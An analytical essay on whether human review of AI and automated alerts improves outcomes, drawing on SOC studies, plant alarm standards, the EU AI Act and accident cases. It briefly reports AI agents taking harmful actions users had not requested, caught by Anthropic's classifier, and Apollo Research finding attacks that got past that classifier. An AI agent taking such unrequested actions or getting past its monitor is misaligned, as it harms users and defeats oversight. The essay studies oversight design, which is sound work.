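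The AI did not significantly reduce the share of participants who failed to bring the plant under control in any of the three faults. Filtering the alarms did so only in the flood, where group 2 failed less often than group 1. That result is tentative because its p-value was 0.034 and it was one of about 30 tests, of which one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

The plant experiment cannot show how people respond to bad advice, because no group received deliberately wrong instructions. During the pressure-control fault, participants with the AI opened fewer of the standard procedures. This saves time when the advice is right, but opening a procedure is one way to notice that the advice is wrong. Opening fewer procedures could therefore be efficiency or complacency, depending on how reliable the AI is.

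### Which remedies have worked

An organisation might add a second reviewer, or a reminder to check, to catch the AI's mistakes. Skitka tested both in a second experiment, in which 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. For half of them, the aid's instructions came with the word "Verify". The researchers also trained the students in one of three ways. They told some that they could verify the instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

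Pairs made as many errors as individuals, and neither the prompt nor the order to verify made a significant difference. Students who were taught about the errors made fewer errors of commission, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) for those with the ordinary training. None of the measures reduced errors of omission. The reduction in errors of commission is slightly more encouraging than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training.

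The experiment with pairs was not a good test of an independent second review. One student pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems. In a SOC, a second analyst could examine the logs without knowing the first analyst's decision or the AI's verdict, and might do better.

Making people accountable for the result is another common proposal and part of the case for human-only resolution. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly affect their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This does not prove that feeling accountable made them careful, because careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the findings suggest that an organisation cannot ensure proper checks just by recording a reviewer's name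 beside each disposition.

Another option is to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has made a first judgement. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that delaying recommendations can reduce over-reliance, but can also lead people, especially experienced analysts who distrust AI, to ignore good advice. The article does not test such a delay with security alerts. The reviewer would also have to investigate every alert before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI may improve some decisions but would save little of the reviewer's time.

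Singh and colleagues tested an assistant, ContextBuddy, that shows evidence without recommending a verdict. It suggests which information to examine and presents evidence for and against each type of event. In an experiment with 13 people who were not security experts, classification accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time to check an alert fell by 24%. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small, and they do not show that withholding the verdict caused the improvement, because the assistant also helped people find useful evidence. Comparing ContextBuddy with a version that showed the same evidence and a verdict would separate the two effects. An assistant that picks the evidence can also leave out something important, even if it never recommends an answer.

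All the measured results for these remedies come from laboratory tasks or flight simulators. The evidence for showing confidence scores in alert triage is even weaker, consisting of recommendations and a simulation without people. None of these experiments measured how often working SOC analysts accept a wrong verdict that comes with an LLM's written investigation.

A SOC could measure how the AI's verdict influences its analysts by putting copies of known attacks into its queue. Some analysts would see each attack with a wrong benign verdict and a write-up supporting it, while others would see only the logs. If 84% of the analysts with only the logs escalated the attack, but only 50% of those shown the verdict did, the wrong verdict and its write-up would have lowered detection by 34 percentage points. The SOC would also need to test correct verdicts to find out whether the AI's help on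 those alerts makes up for the loss.

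## Whether the human decision improves the result

If an organisation acts only when an AI flags an event and a person confirms the alert, it stops a harmful event only if both of them catch it. The overall result is a product:

final detection = AI's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate on flagged events

False alarms work the same way:

final false alarm rate = AI's false alarm rate × share of false alerts that the reviewer confirms

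Neither of the reviewer's figures can exceed 1, so the human step can remove false alarms but cannot raise detection.

Medical testing uses the same arithmetic. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, compare an AND rule, which requires two positive tests for a diagnosis, with an OR rule, which requires only one. The AND rule is also called "believe-the-negative" because a single negative result rules out the diagnosis. Similarly, if an organisation lets only people act on alerts, a reviewer's "no" overrides the AI's alert. The OR rule catches more cases than either test alone but also produces more false alarms, so the choice between the rules depends on whether missed cases or false alarms are worse.

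*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual order of tests under an AND rule, which counts a person as positive only if both tests are positive. A sensitive test comes first to find nearly everyone who is infected, and a more specific test then confirms the positives. In the article's example, the first test detects 95% of infected people and the second detects 80%. If their errors are independent, the two tests together detect only 76%.

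### A simulation of full review

Aljumaily and colleagues applied this to security alerts in their 2026 simulation. Three detectors monitor events, of which 2% are attacks, and any one of them can raise an alert. Together they catch 98.4% of attacks but also flag 14.3% of harmless events. The simulated analyst confirms 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. For 10,000 events, the results are:

| | Attacks stopped, of 200 | Harmless events disrupted, of 9,800 |
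|---|---:|---:|
| Software acts on every alert | 197 | 1,398 |
| A person reviews every alert | 177 | 70 |

Full review lowers the detection rate from 0.984 to 0.885 and the false alarm rate from 0.143 to 0.007. It prevents about 1,330 needless responses but lets 20 more attacks through.

The analyst's accuracy in the simulation is an assumption and is probably too high. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, states that experienced analysts correctly identify 85–90% of true alerts and wrongly accept 20–30% of false ones, but it gives no source for these figures. At the midpoints of those ranges, final detection would be 0.86 and the false alarm rate would be 0.036, five times the simulation's rate. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, whose participants were mostly students, the group whose alerts were 86%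 false escalated an average of 69% of the true ones, which would lower final detection to 0.68.

### Alerts that nobody reaches

Few SOCs can review every alert, so the result also depends on what happens to the alerts that analysts don't review. In the simulation, software acts on all of these. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is why detection falls as analysts review more.

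Under a strict human-only rule, the remaining alerts wait instead. Putting that default into the same equations, with analysts still picking alerts at random, gives very different results:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection if software acts on the rest | False alarm rate | Detection if the rest wait | False alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 0.97 | 0.126 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.109 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
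| 100% | 0.89 | 0.007 | 0.89 | 0.007 |

With the same analysts and detectors, and capacity to review 12% of alerts, the SOC stops 194 of the 200 attacks under one default and 21 under the other. Under the second default, more review raises detection instead of lowering it, because each extra review gives the SOC another chance to stop an attack.

Even when software acts on the alerts that analysts don't review, human review can increase the share of attacks stopped if the automatic response is unreliable. Suppose the response fails on 15% of attacks when software starts it but always works when an analyst does. An analyst who confirms 90% of true alerts then stops 90% of those attacks, while the software stops 85%.

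Aljumaily and colleagues' equations do not support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. When analysts pick alerts at random, each additional review has the same expected effect as the one before, so if one review is worth doing, so are all the others. The best amount could fall in between only if the simulation included something it leaves out, such as analysts becoming less accurate as their workload grows.

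A third default is to pause the suspicious activity until a person decides. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session this way. In the simulation, pausing everything that nobody has reviewed would stop the same 97% of attacks at 12% capacity. It would also hold up 12.6% of harmless events, but a pause usually does less damage than deleting a file or isolating a server, provided somebody eventually lifts it. Pausing works for an agent's next command or a suspicious email, but not for an overheating reactor, which keeps heating while the operator works out what the alarm means.

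### How ranking changes the result

Analysts seldom pick alerts at random. If they review the most suspicious ones first and the rest wait, the formula gains a third factor:

final detection = AI's hit rate × share of true alerts reached × reviewer's hit rate

The 10,000 simulated events produce about 1,594 alerts, of which 197 are true. A reviewer with capacity for 12% of the alerts can check 191. A random selection of that size would contain about 24 true alerts. If a ranking put half of the true alerts among the top 191, detection would rise from 0.11 to 0.44. A perfect ranking would raise it to 0.86, almost as high as with full review. But a perfect ranking would make the reviewer unnecessary, since software could act on the top 197 alerts and ignore the others.

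The best order for reviewing alerts depends on what happens to the ones nobody reviews. If software acts on them, starting with the most suspicious alerts is a mistake, because analysts spend their time on true alerts and wrongly dismiss some, while the software acts on the false ones. With a perfect ranking and 12% capacity, detection would be 0.89 and the false alarm rate would stay at 0.143. Random selection does better on both measures. Aljumaily and colleagues expect that reviewing the highest-priority alerts first would generally improve their results, but because their software acts on unreviewed alerts, it would make them worse if priority means the likelihood of an attack. Analysts in such a SOC should start with the alerts most likely to be false, or those where a mistaken response would do the most damage.

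Analysts can also reach more alerts by spending less time on each. Suppose they review a random quarter of the alerts and catch 90% of the real attacks among them, while the rest wait. If they halve their time per alert, they can review half. Even if they then caught only 60% of the real attacks they reviewed, the share of all attacks caught would rise from 22.5% to 30%. Hurrying can therefore stop more attacks even when it makes each decision less accurate. The gain is smaller when alerts are ranked well, because the additional alerts are mostly false.

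### Recombining the results of Anthropic's tester study

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command among routine permission requests, provides real data for the same comparison. Anthropic also ran its automated classifier on the commands. It reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other two counts follow from the totals:

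| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 commands, and the testers alone stopped 13.6%. Requiring both to stop a command would have stopped 137 (13.0%), while letting either stop it would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers did not see the classifier's verdict, so the 13.0% figure illustrates the rule but does not predict how people would behave under it. Even if a warning made them more careful, they would have to confirm every block the classifier made to match what it achieved alone.

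The phrase "human approval required" can describe two different rules. Under the first, a person must approve the command and the classifier can also block it, so either of them can prevent harm. Under the second, a person must approve the block, so the command runs unless the classifier flags it and the person agrees to stop it. An organisation therefore needs to specify whether the person approves the command or the block.

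These figures cover only dangerous commands, so they do not measure how much legitimate work the OR rule would interrupt. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a company that uses the classifier, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but Anthropic does not report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the classifier's figure would be lower if the pipeline flagged more classifier sessions for trivial reasons.

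### People filtering real alerts

An earlier experiment is more favourable to human review. *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator* (Sommestad and Hunstad, 2013) compared the raw output of an intrusion detector with the output of a system administrator who used it, while attackers targeted five computer networks over four days. The administrator significantly increased the share of alarms that corresponded to attacks, and the probability of detecting an attack did not fall significantly.

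This matches the formula's prediction for a good reviewer. However, the lack of a significant drop does not prove there was none. If the detector had caught 30 attacks, for example, an administrator who wrongly dismissed 10% of them would have lost only three, and a difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment is good evidence that a competent person can remove false alarms, but weaker evidence that they can do so without also dismissing real attacks.

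*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in daily work. Two of the researchers spent about 14 months as analysts in a university SOC and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. The analysts deleted the recommended action from 34 reports, twice because someone had already taken it, and never added one of their own.

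These analysts could have raised detection because they also saw the alerts that the assistant considered benign. Reviewers who see only the alerts an AI passes on cannot correct its wrong dismissals. However, the published counts imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. They did upgrade two of its 40 uncertain verdicts to malicious.

The assistant and the analysts directly disagreed on seven tickets, and each time the assistant chose malicious and the analyst chose benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the assistant. That alert included a link to known malware as background information, and the assistant reported the malware as though it were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, a firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analyst saw nothing left to do.

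Nobody checked the 108 decisions independently. The analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant and read its reasoning before deciding. The study therefore shows that people mostly used their authority to cancel actions, but not how often they were right.

### When human filtering pays

Whether the loss in detection is acceptable depends on costs. Let p be the precision of the alerts, t the share of true alerts that the reviewer confirms, and w the share of false alerts that the reviewer wrongly confirms. Compared with software that acts on every alert, human review pays when:

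(1 − p) × (1 − w) × cost of a needless response > p × (1 − t) × cost of a miss + cost of a review

The left side is the average saving per alert from the needless responses the reviewer prevents. The right side is the average cost of the attacks the reviewer wrongly dismisses, plus the cost of the reviewer's time.

In the simulation, p is about 12%, t is 90% and w is 5%. If reviews were free, human review would be better than automatic action as long as a miss cost less than about 67 times as much as a needless response. If a needless response costs $100 and a review costs $10, human review is the best option when a miss costs between about $130 and about $5,900. Ignoring the alerts is better below that range, and letting the software act is better above it.

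The upper limit falls quickly as the detector improves. If half of the alerts were true, it would drop from $5,900 to $750, because reviewers would have fewer false alarms to remove and could dismiss more true alerts by mistake. Human filtering is therefore most valuable when the detector is imprecise, but the many false alerts from such a detector also make reviewers more likely to stop paying attention.

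Delay can cancel the savings from human review. If a miss costs $2,000 in the example, human review saves about $49 per alert. The reviewer eventually confirms about one alert in nine as an attack, so the saving disappears if each of those attacks does more than about $440 of damage while its alert waits. A SOC that takes hours to reach an alert could lose money through human review even if its analysts are accurate.

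The condition also assumes that every miss is equally harmful. In practice, a SOC would apply it separately to different kinds of alert, since mistakenly isolating a laptop does far less harm than mistakenly shutting down a payment system.

### What the formulas omit

A single average for reviewers' accuracy hides most of the value of local context. In the university SOC, the assistant was uncertain about 15 alerts that analysts closed as benign. The same pattern set off all 15, and each involved a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a computer on a private network reachable from outside. Students there often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but the assistant had no access to that information. *A Controlled Experiment* cites work by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, who found that knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general security expertise did. Reviewers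 may be much more accurate than the averages above if they know the network, and less accurate if they don't.

That advantage may be temporary, because somebody can tell the assistant that student tunnels are common. But an attacker can also use a tunnel, so neither the analyst nor the assistant should treat every tunnel as harmless.

A detector's hit rate describes only the attacks it was tested on, so it may not hold for new kinds. Anthropic gave its classifier more context after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. On further attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the final miss rate of 7% across Apollo's attacks does not apply to real use. Suppose a detector catches 98% of familiar attacks but only 20% of a new kind.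 If a reviewer confirms 90% of the alerts for the new kind, only 18% of those attacks are detected. However good the reviewer is at recognising new attacks, the other 80% never raise an alert for them to review.

The third omission is that people and software can make the same mistakes. The product formula remains exact if the reviewer's rates are measured on flagged events, but it can mislead if they are measured on a more ordinary mix. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of all harmless events. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the final false alarm rate in the simulation would be 0.007. But if the AI also wrongly flagged every harmless event that the reviewer would confirm, the rate would be 0.05, seven times as high. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot*, a study of tests for the horse disease glanders, also describes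 how requiring two positive tests removes fewer false positives when the tests tend to err together.

The tester study shows a mild version of this. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 dangerous commands would have got past both, instead of 110. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed were somewhat harder for people to recognise too, so as a backup, people caught a smaller share of them than of dangerous commands overall.

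A second opinion is more useful when it draws on different evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that in its own system, AIDA, the last AI agent changed the proposed verdict on 31 of 1,247 alerts and never overturned a correct one. Review stages in other systems, which worked from the same context as the first agent, tended to change verdicts in the wrong direction. Even with separate review, AIDA missed seven attacks, three of which met the study's test for exact duplicates with ambiguous labels. The available records were probably not enough to tell those three from harmless activity, in which case a human reviewer with the same records could only have guessed.

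## When a human decision counts as oversight

A reviewer who removes false alarms may not be overseeing anything, because someone who dismissed every alert would remove them too. However, each of the five tests of real oversight has a sign that an organisation can measure.

| Test | Measurable sign |
|---|---|
| Time | Time spent per alert, compared with the time a careful review takes |
| Information | Records the reviewer opened before deciding |
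| Telling true from false | Share of planted true alerts escalated and planted false ones dismissed |
| Power to act | Share of decisions that took effect in time |
| Unreached alerts | Number and age of open alerts, and what happened to them |

### Time and information

Time per alert means little without a standard to compare it with. A SOC can set one for each type of alert by timing several analysts as they work through a sample with no queue waiting. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, sees lack of time as one problem in the review of Gmail account bans. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

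A reviewer with access to a record may still not find it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. They built six cases from alarms the SOC had received some weeks earlier. Working alone with their usual tools, the analysts had 30 minutes to judge whether each case was a true or false alarm and write down why. Afterwards, the analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's equipment database.

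Three of the best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the equipment database. One of the weakest finished in 18 minutes and felt very confident, without having looked at details such as addresses and domains. A record of which entries each analyst opened would have shown this difference. But opening an entry does not prove that someone read it, so such a record is more useful for finding poor reviews than for confirming good ones.

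### Telling true alerts from false ones

The 12 analysts judged 60 of the 72 alarms correctly, or 83%. But four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who called everything false would have scored 67%. The analysts recognised 19 of the 24 true alarms (79%) and wrongly accepted five of the 48 false ones (10%). Three alarms were left undecided. The analysts clearly did better than chance, but slightly worse than Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

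Moosmann and colleagues scored a case about routine Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but they call it a true alarm in a footnote because the machine should not have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, only 54 of the 72 decisions (75%) were correct, and the analysts recognised only 61% of the true alarms.

A SOC can run a similar test by planting cases with known answers in its live queue, but it needs many of them. If a reviewer catches nine of ten planted attacks, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. Planting many attacks also makes true alerts more common, and people miss fewer of them when they are common, so the test will probably overstate the reviewers' usual catch rate.

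### A dismissed alert that still brought the police

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding an empty bag of Doritos. According to *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, a CNN report by Tsui and Sottile, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not immediately realise that the alert had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's resource officer, who called the county police. The student said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed a gun at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

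The security staff judged the alert quickly and correctly, but this did not protect the student because the principal knew about the alert and not about its cancellation. Omnilert, the company that operates the detector, told CNN that "the process functioned as intended" by prioritising safety through rapid human verification. However, the police response evidently did not depend on the result of that verification, since the police came even though the staff had cancelled the alert. The staff were therefore not a gate by Baum and Laux's test.

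The breach at Target shows the opposite failure, in which nobody acted on a correct escalation. An organisation can find such gaps by counting the dismissed alerts that someone acted on anyway and the escalated alerts that led to no action. It can also send a test alert, cancel it, and check that the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

The age of the oldest alerts is a better sign that some are never reached than the average age, which analysts can bring down by closing easy new alerts while a few old ones stay open. A SOC should also count bulk closures separately, since a manager can clear a whole backlog with one command without anyone having reviewed the alerts.

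### Correct decisions with wrong reasons

In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts correctly explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions, although the case-by-case table adds up to 23. They gave a wrong or vague explanation for 35 and none for three. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight correctly explained why, helped by a database entry that identified the scanner. Eleven correctly dismissed an alarm about traffic that a firewall rule explicitly allowed for software developers, but only one gave the right reason. Some analysts said they judged alerts by whether something felt normal.

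The analysts may have understood more than they wrote. They had about five minutes per case, including the writing, and could not consult colleagues, which nearly all of them normally do when unsure. The scoring was also strict and partly subjective. One of the three scorers rejected "developer test" as too vague, although it was the only explanation of the developer case that the study finally accepted. All 12 analysts came from one SOC, and four had been in the job for less than six months. The SOC was not using any AI tools, so the study does not show whether AI help would lead to better or worse reasons.

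A reviewer can make a correct decision without a correct reason. Whether that counts as oversight depends on what the reviewer would have done if the facts had been different. An analyst who dismisses an alert about developer traffic because the traffic looks normal might also dismiss similar traffic from an intruder, and would then be right only when the traffic is harmless.

A SOC can check whether reviewers respond to the evidence by planting pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. For example, the traffic might come from the developers' part of the network in one case and from the payroll department in the other. A reviewer who dismisses the developer case and escalates the payroll case is responding to the evidence, even if they can't explain how, while one who dismisses both is not, however convincing their written reasons are. Because the check doesn't rely on explanations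 that people construct afterwards, it is fair to experienced analysts who recognise a pattern before they can describe it.

A correct decision without a reason can be oversight of the event, but it gives other people almost no way to oversee the reviewer. A colleague who reads "developer test" as the reason for a decision can check the claim and perhaps write an exception for such traffic, but can do little with "looks normal".

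### How safety engineering credits an operator

Safety engineers have to decide how much they may lower a plant's estimated risk because an operator will respond to an alarm. They use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure happens once every ten years on average. If the alarm and the operator together fail one time in five, an accident happens on average once every 50 years. The safeguard has reduced the risk by a factor of five, which is one divided by its probability of failure.

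HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one function. If a plant relies on this function to prevent a major accident and claims that it reduces the risk by a factor of ten or less, the alarm needs extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. If the plant claims a larger reduction, meaning the function fails less than once in ten demands, HSE classes the whole function as a safety instrumented system, and the plant has to follow the functional-safety standard IEC 61511.

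EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* sets the same boundary and requires such a function to meet at least safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four levels. The limit on failures explicitly includes the operator's action. The first edition of the standard, from IEC (2003), requires designers to specify how available and reliable the operator's action is and include this in their calculations. A later edition has replaced it, but HSE confirms that the current standard still allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system.

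The equipment uses up part of the permitted failures. If each part fails independently, the probability that the whole function fails is:

1 − (1 − sensor and alarm) × (1 − operator) × (1 − valve)

Suppose the sensor and alarm fail on 2% of demands and the valve on 3%. To keep the failure rate of the whole function below 10%, the operator's failure rate must stay below about 5.3%, or one in 19. This is hard to prove, because even to show with 95% confidence that an operator fails less than once in ten demands, a plant would need 29 realistic drills in a row without a failure, and operators who expect a drill may do better than usual.

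HSE sets no figure for operator reliability, and its guidance does not cover methods of estimating human reliability because they need expert application and are open to user error. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that some practitioners give no credit for an operator's response, while others claim it reduces risk by a factor of more than ten. It also warns that this response should never be the last defence against significant harm. Honeywell, which sells alarm-management software, says in *De-mystifying Alarm Management Standards* that some plants assume an unrealistic probability of operator failure, especially where alarms exceed the industry's limits.

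By this measure, the SOC analysts in the field study would earn little credit for reducing risk. They dismissed or failed to decide five of the 24 true alarms, so even with a perfect detector they would reduce the risk by less than a factor of five. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because plant engineers can give an important alarm one clear meaning and a prepared response, while a security analyst has to work out what happened. But an organisation that calls an AI system safe because a person checks it is also making a claim about how often that person fails. Organisations that rely on human review of AI often don't quantify this, although plants must do so to claim a large reduction in risk.

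### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output
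- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover information and the power to act quite well. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, a required catch rate or a rule for alerts that nobody gets to. A court or regulator could still find that someone with no time to review cannot oversee effectively. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself, since teaching students about it only partly reduced their errors in Skitka's flight experiment.

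Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person resolve every alert. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

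Most detectors in a SOC probably fall outside Article 14. The Act counts safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but one of its recitals excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

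### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Green (2021) argues that rules of this kind can do harm even when organisations obey them. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can then answer objections to a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the blame for errors shifts from the vendor and the agency to frontline staff.

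His argument depends on whether people can do the checking, which varies by task. Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved the dangerous command, which strongly supports him. The system administrator in Sommestad and Hunstad's experiment filtered alarms well, which counts against a general claim that people cannot oversee software. Even good reviewers only decide individual cases and can't settle whether an agency should use the algorithm at all.

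Green therefore wants to move the main check from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. The first step resembles the plant rules, which credit an operator's response only if the plant can support its claim. The second step has no obvious equivalent in a private SOC, although customers and regulators could ask for the same evidence.

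*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who is blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and drained cooling water. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the instrument the operators used instead misled them. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Early news coverage mainly blamed human error, though the plant's design and management had left the operators with wrong information.

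Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Elish points out that, under certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilots the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilots can have failed under those standards.

Her evidence is a selection of accidents and public accounts of them, and she does not analyse legal liability. She offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer by the time the press reported it. Operators are therefore more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. A SOC analyst whose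 name is on a wrongly dismissed alert fits that description well.

The Kenwood case fits only partly. Stevens, of the AFRO newspaper, reports that the school district promised to retrain staff in response, which treats the failure as the staff's. But according to The Banner, a councilman and former fire chief spoke of "multiple failure points" and had called for a review of the procedures around the technology.

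One reply from supporters of human decisions is that people harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it before someone with the power to reverse it. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. Contestability is a good reason to offer a human appeal, but an appeal can come after a machine has acted, so it does not require a person to resolve every alert. An appeal also depends on knowing the reasons for the decision, because someone who learns only that their activity looked suspicious has little to dispute.

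Another reply appeals to legal responsibility. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. But those people can include the designers who chose the alert threshold and the managers who set the staffing. The AI Act places its duties on the companies that provide and use a system, so the law can assign responsibility without making the reviewer the main person to blame.

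Probably the strongest reply is that a person can stop the system when it fails in a way its designers did not foresee. Stopping something can also make matters worse, as it did at Three Mile Island, so Article 14's requirement for a safe state matters. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 shows the danger of relying on the person alone. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, but this did not work while Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver did not brake in time. Elish reports that the Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian.

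A person with a stop button is most useful in addition to automatic protection, provided they have the time and information to use the button. In Baum and Laux's terms, that person is a switch. This is a reason to give people authority over the system, but not to require a person to approve every response or dismiss every false alarm.

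## Other ways to divide the work between people and machines

An organisation can let only people resolve alerts and still reduce their workload by raising fewer alerts. Process plants do this through alarm rationalisation, which IChemE defines as a review in which engineers check potential alarms against the plant's written principles, select which to keep and document the reason for each. According to Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts*, each alarm must make clear what is abnormal, what the operator should do, how quickly, and what happens if nobody acts. A message that needs no response can go into a log instead.

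### What plants gained by reviewing their alarms

Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, who work for Kuwait's national refining company, describe a review at its Mina Abdullah refinery, where an expansion had added 33 units and 200,000 alarm points. In one part of the plant, five operators each received more than 450 alarms an hour, or more than 75 every ten minutes. The industry limit is ten every ten minutes, even after a major upset.

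The contractors had supplied their alarm lists in different formats, and some settings in the control system did not match the lists. The company's engineers wrote software that merged everything into one database and found the mismatches. Staff from operations, process safety, engineering and maintenance then evaluated the alarms in workshops. The alarm count later fell more than 30-fold. If the same five operators still shared the alarms, each received at most about 2.5 every ten minutes, above the target of one for steady running.

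Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the high count dates from just after commissioning, when a new plant still has many faults to fix. Other plants report smaller gains. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* (2012) describes a refinery in New Brunswick, but the account comes from Honeywell, which sells alarm-management software. In *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, Snelgar (2015) investigated nine of the worst alarms at a coal-fired power plant, including one on a hopper and one on a conveyor's weight meter. He projected that fixing the causes could cut the alarm rate by 40%, which suggests that a plant can remove much of the load by repairing a few sources.

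At one minute per alarm, reviewing 200,000 alarms would take a team more than 3,300 hours. The team could also delete useful alarms. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* warns of this risk because plants mostly judge their alarm systems by counting alarms. The paper compares a chemical unit's alarms before and after a review by how informative they were and whether operators could act on them.

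ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* makes a similar argument, using the example of a site where nuisance alarms filled three or four pages of the alarm list. Operators ignored them, and the alarm horn had been disabled since commissioning. ISA argues that if every alarm meets the definition of an alarm, the number of alarms will stay manageable. That seems right for normal operation, but a major upset can still set off hundreds of alarms that are each justified.

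### Grouping related alerts

Combining related alerts can also shorten the queue. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) explains that an analyst can then work on one group instead of many alerts, and may notice an attack whose individual alerts look harmless. Even simple grouping can greatly reduce the number of items to review. *CT0* (2026) grouped 1.59 million alerts by computer, detector rule and five-minute period, which left 47,064 groups with an average of about 34 alerts each.

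DeepCASE, one of the systems that Ndichu and colleagues review, uses a neural network to summarise the events leading up to each alert, then groups alerts with similar histories into clusters. Analysts label each cluster, and the software applies that label to later alerts that match it. In a test on company data, DeepCASE reduced the analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases.

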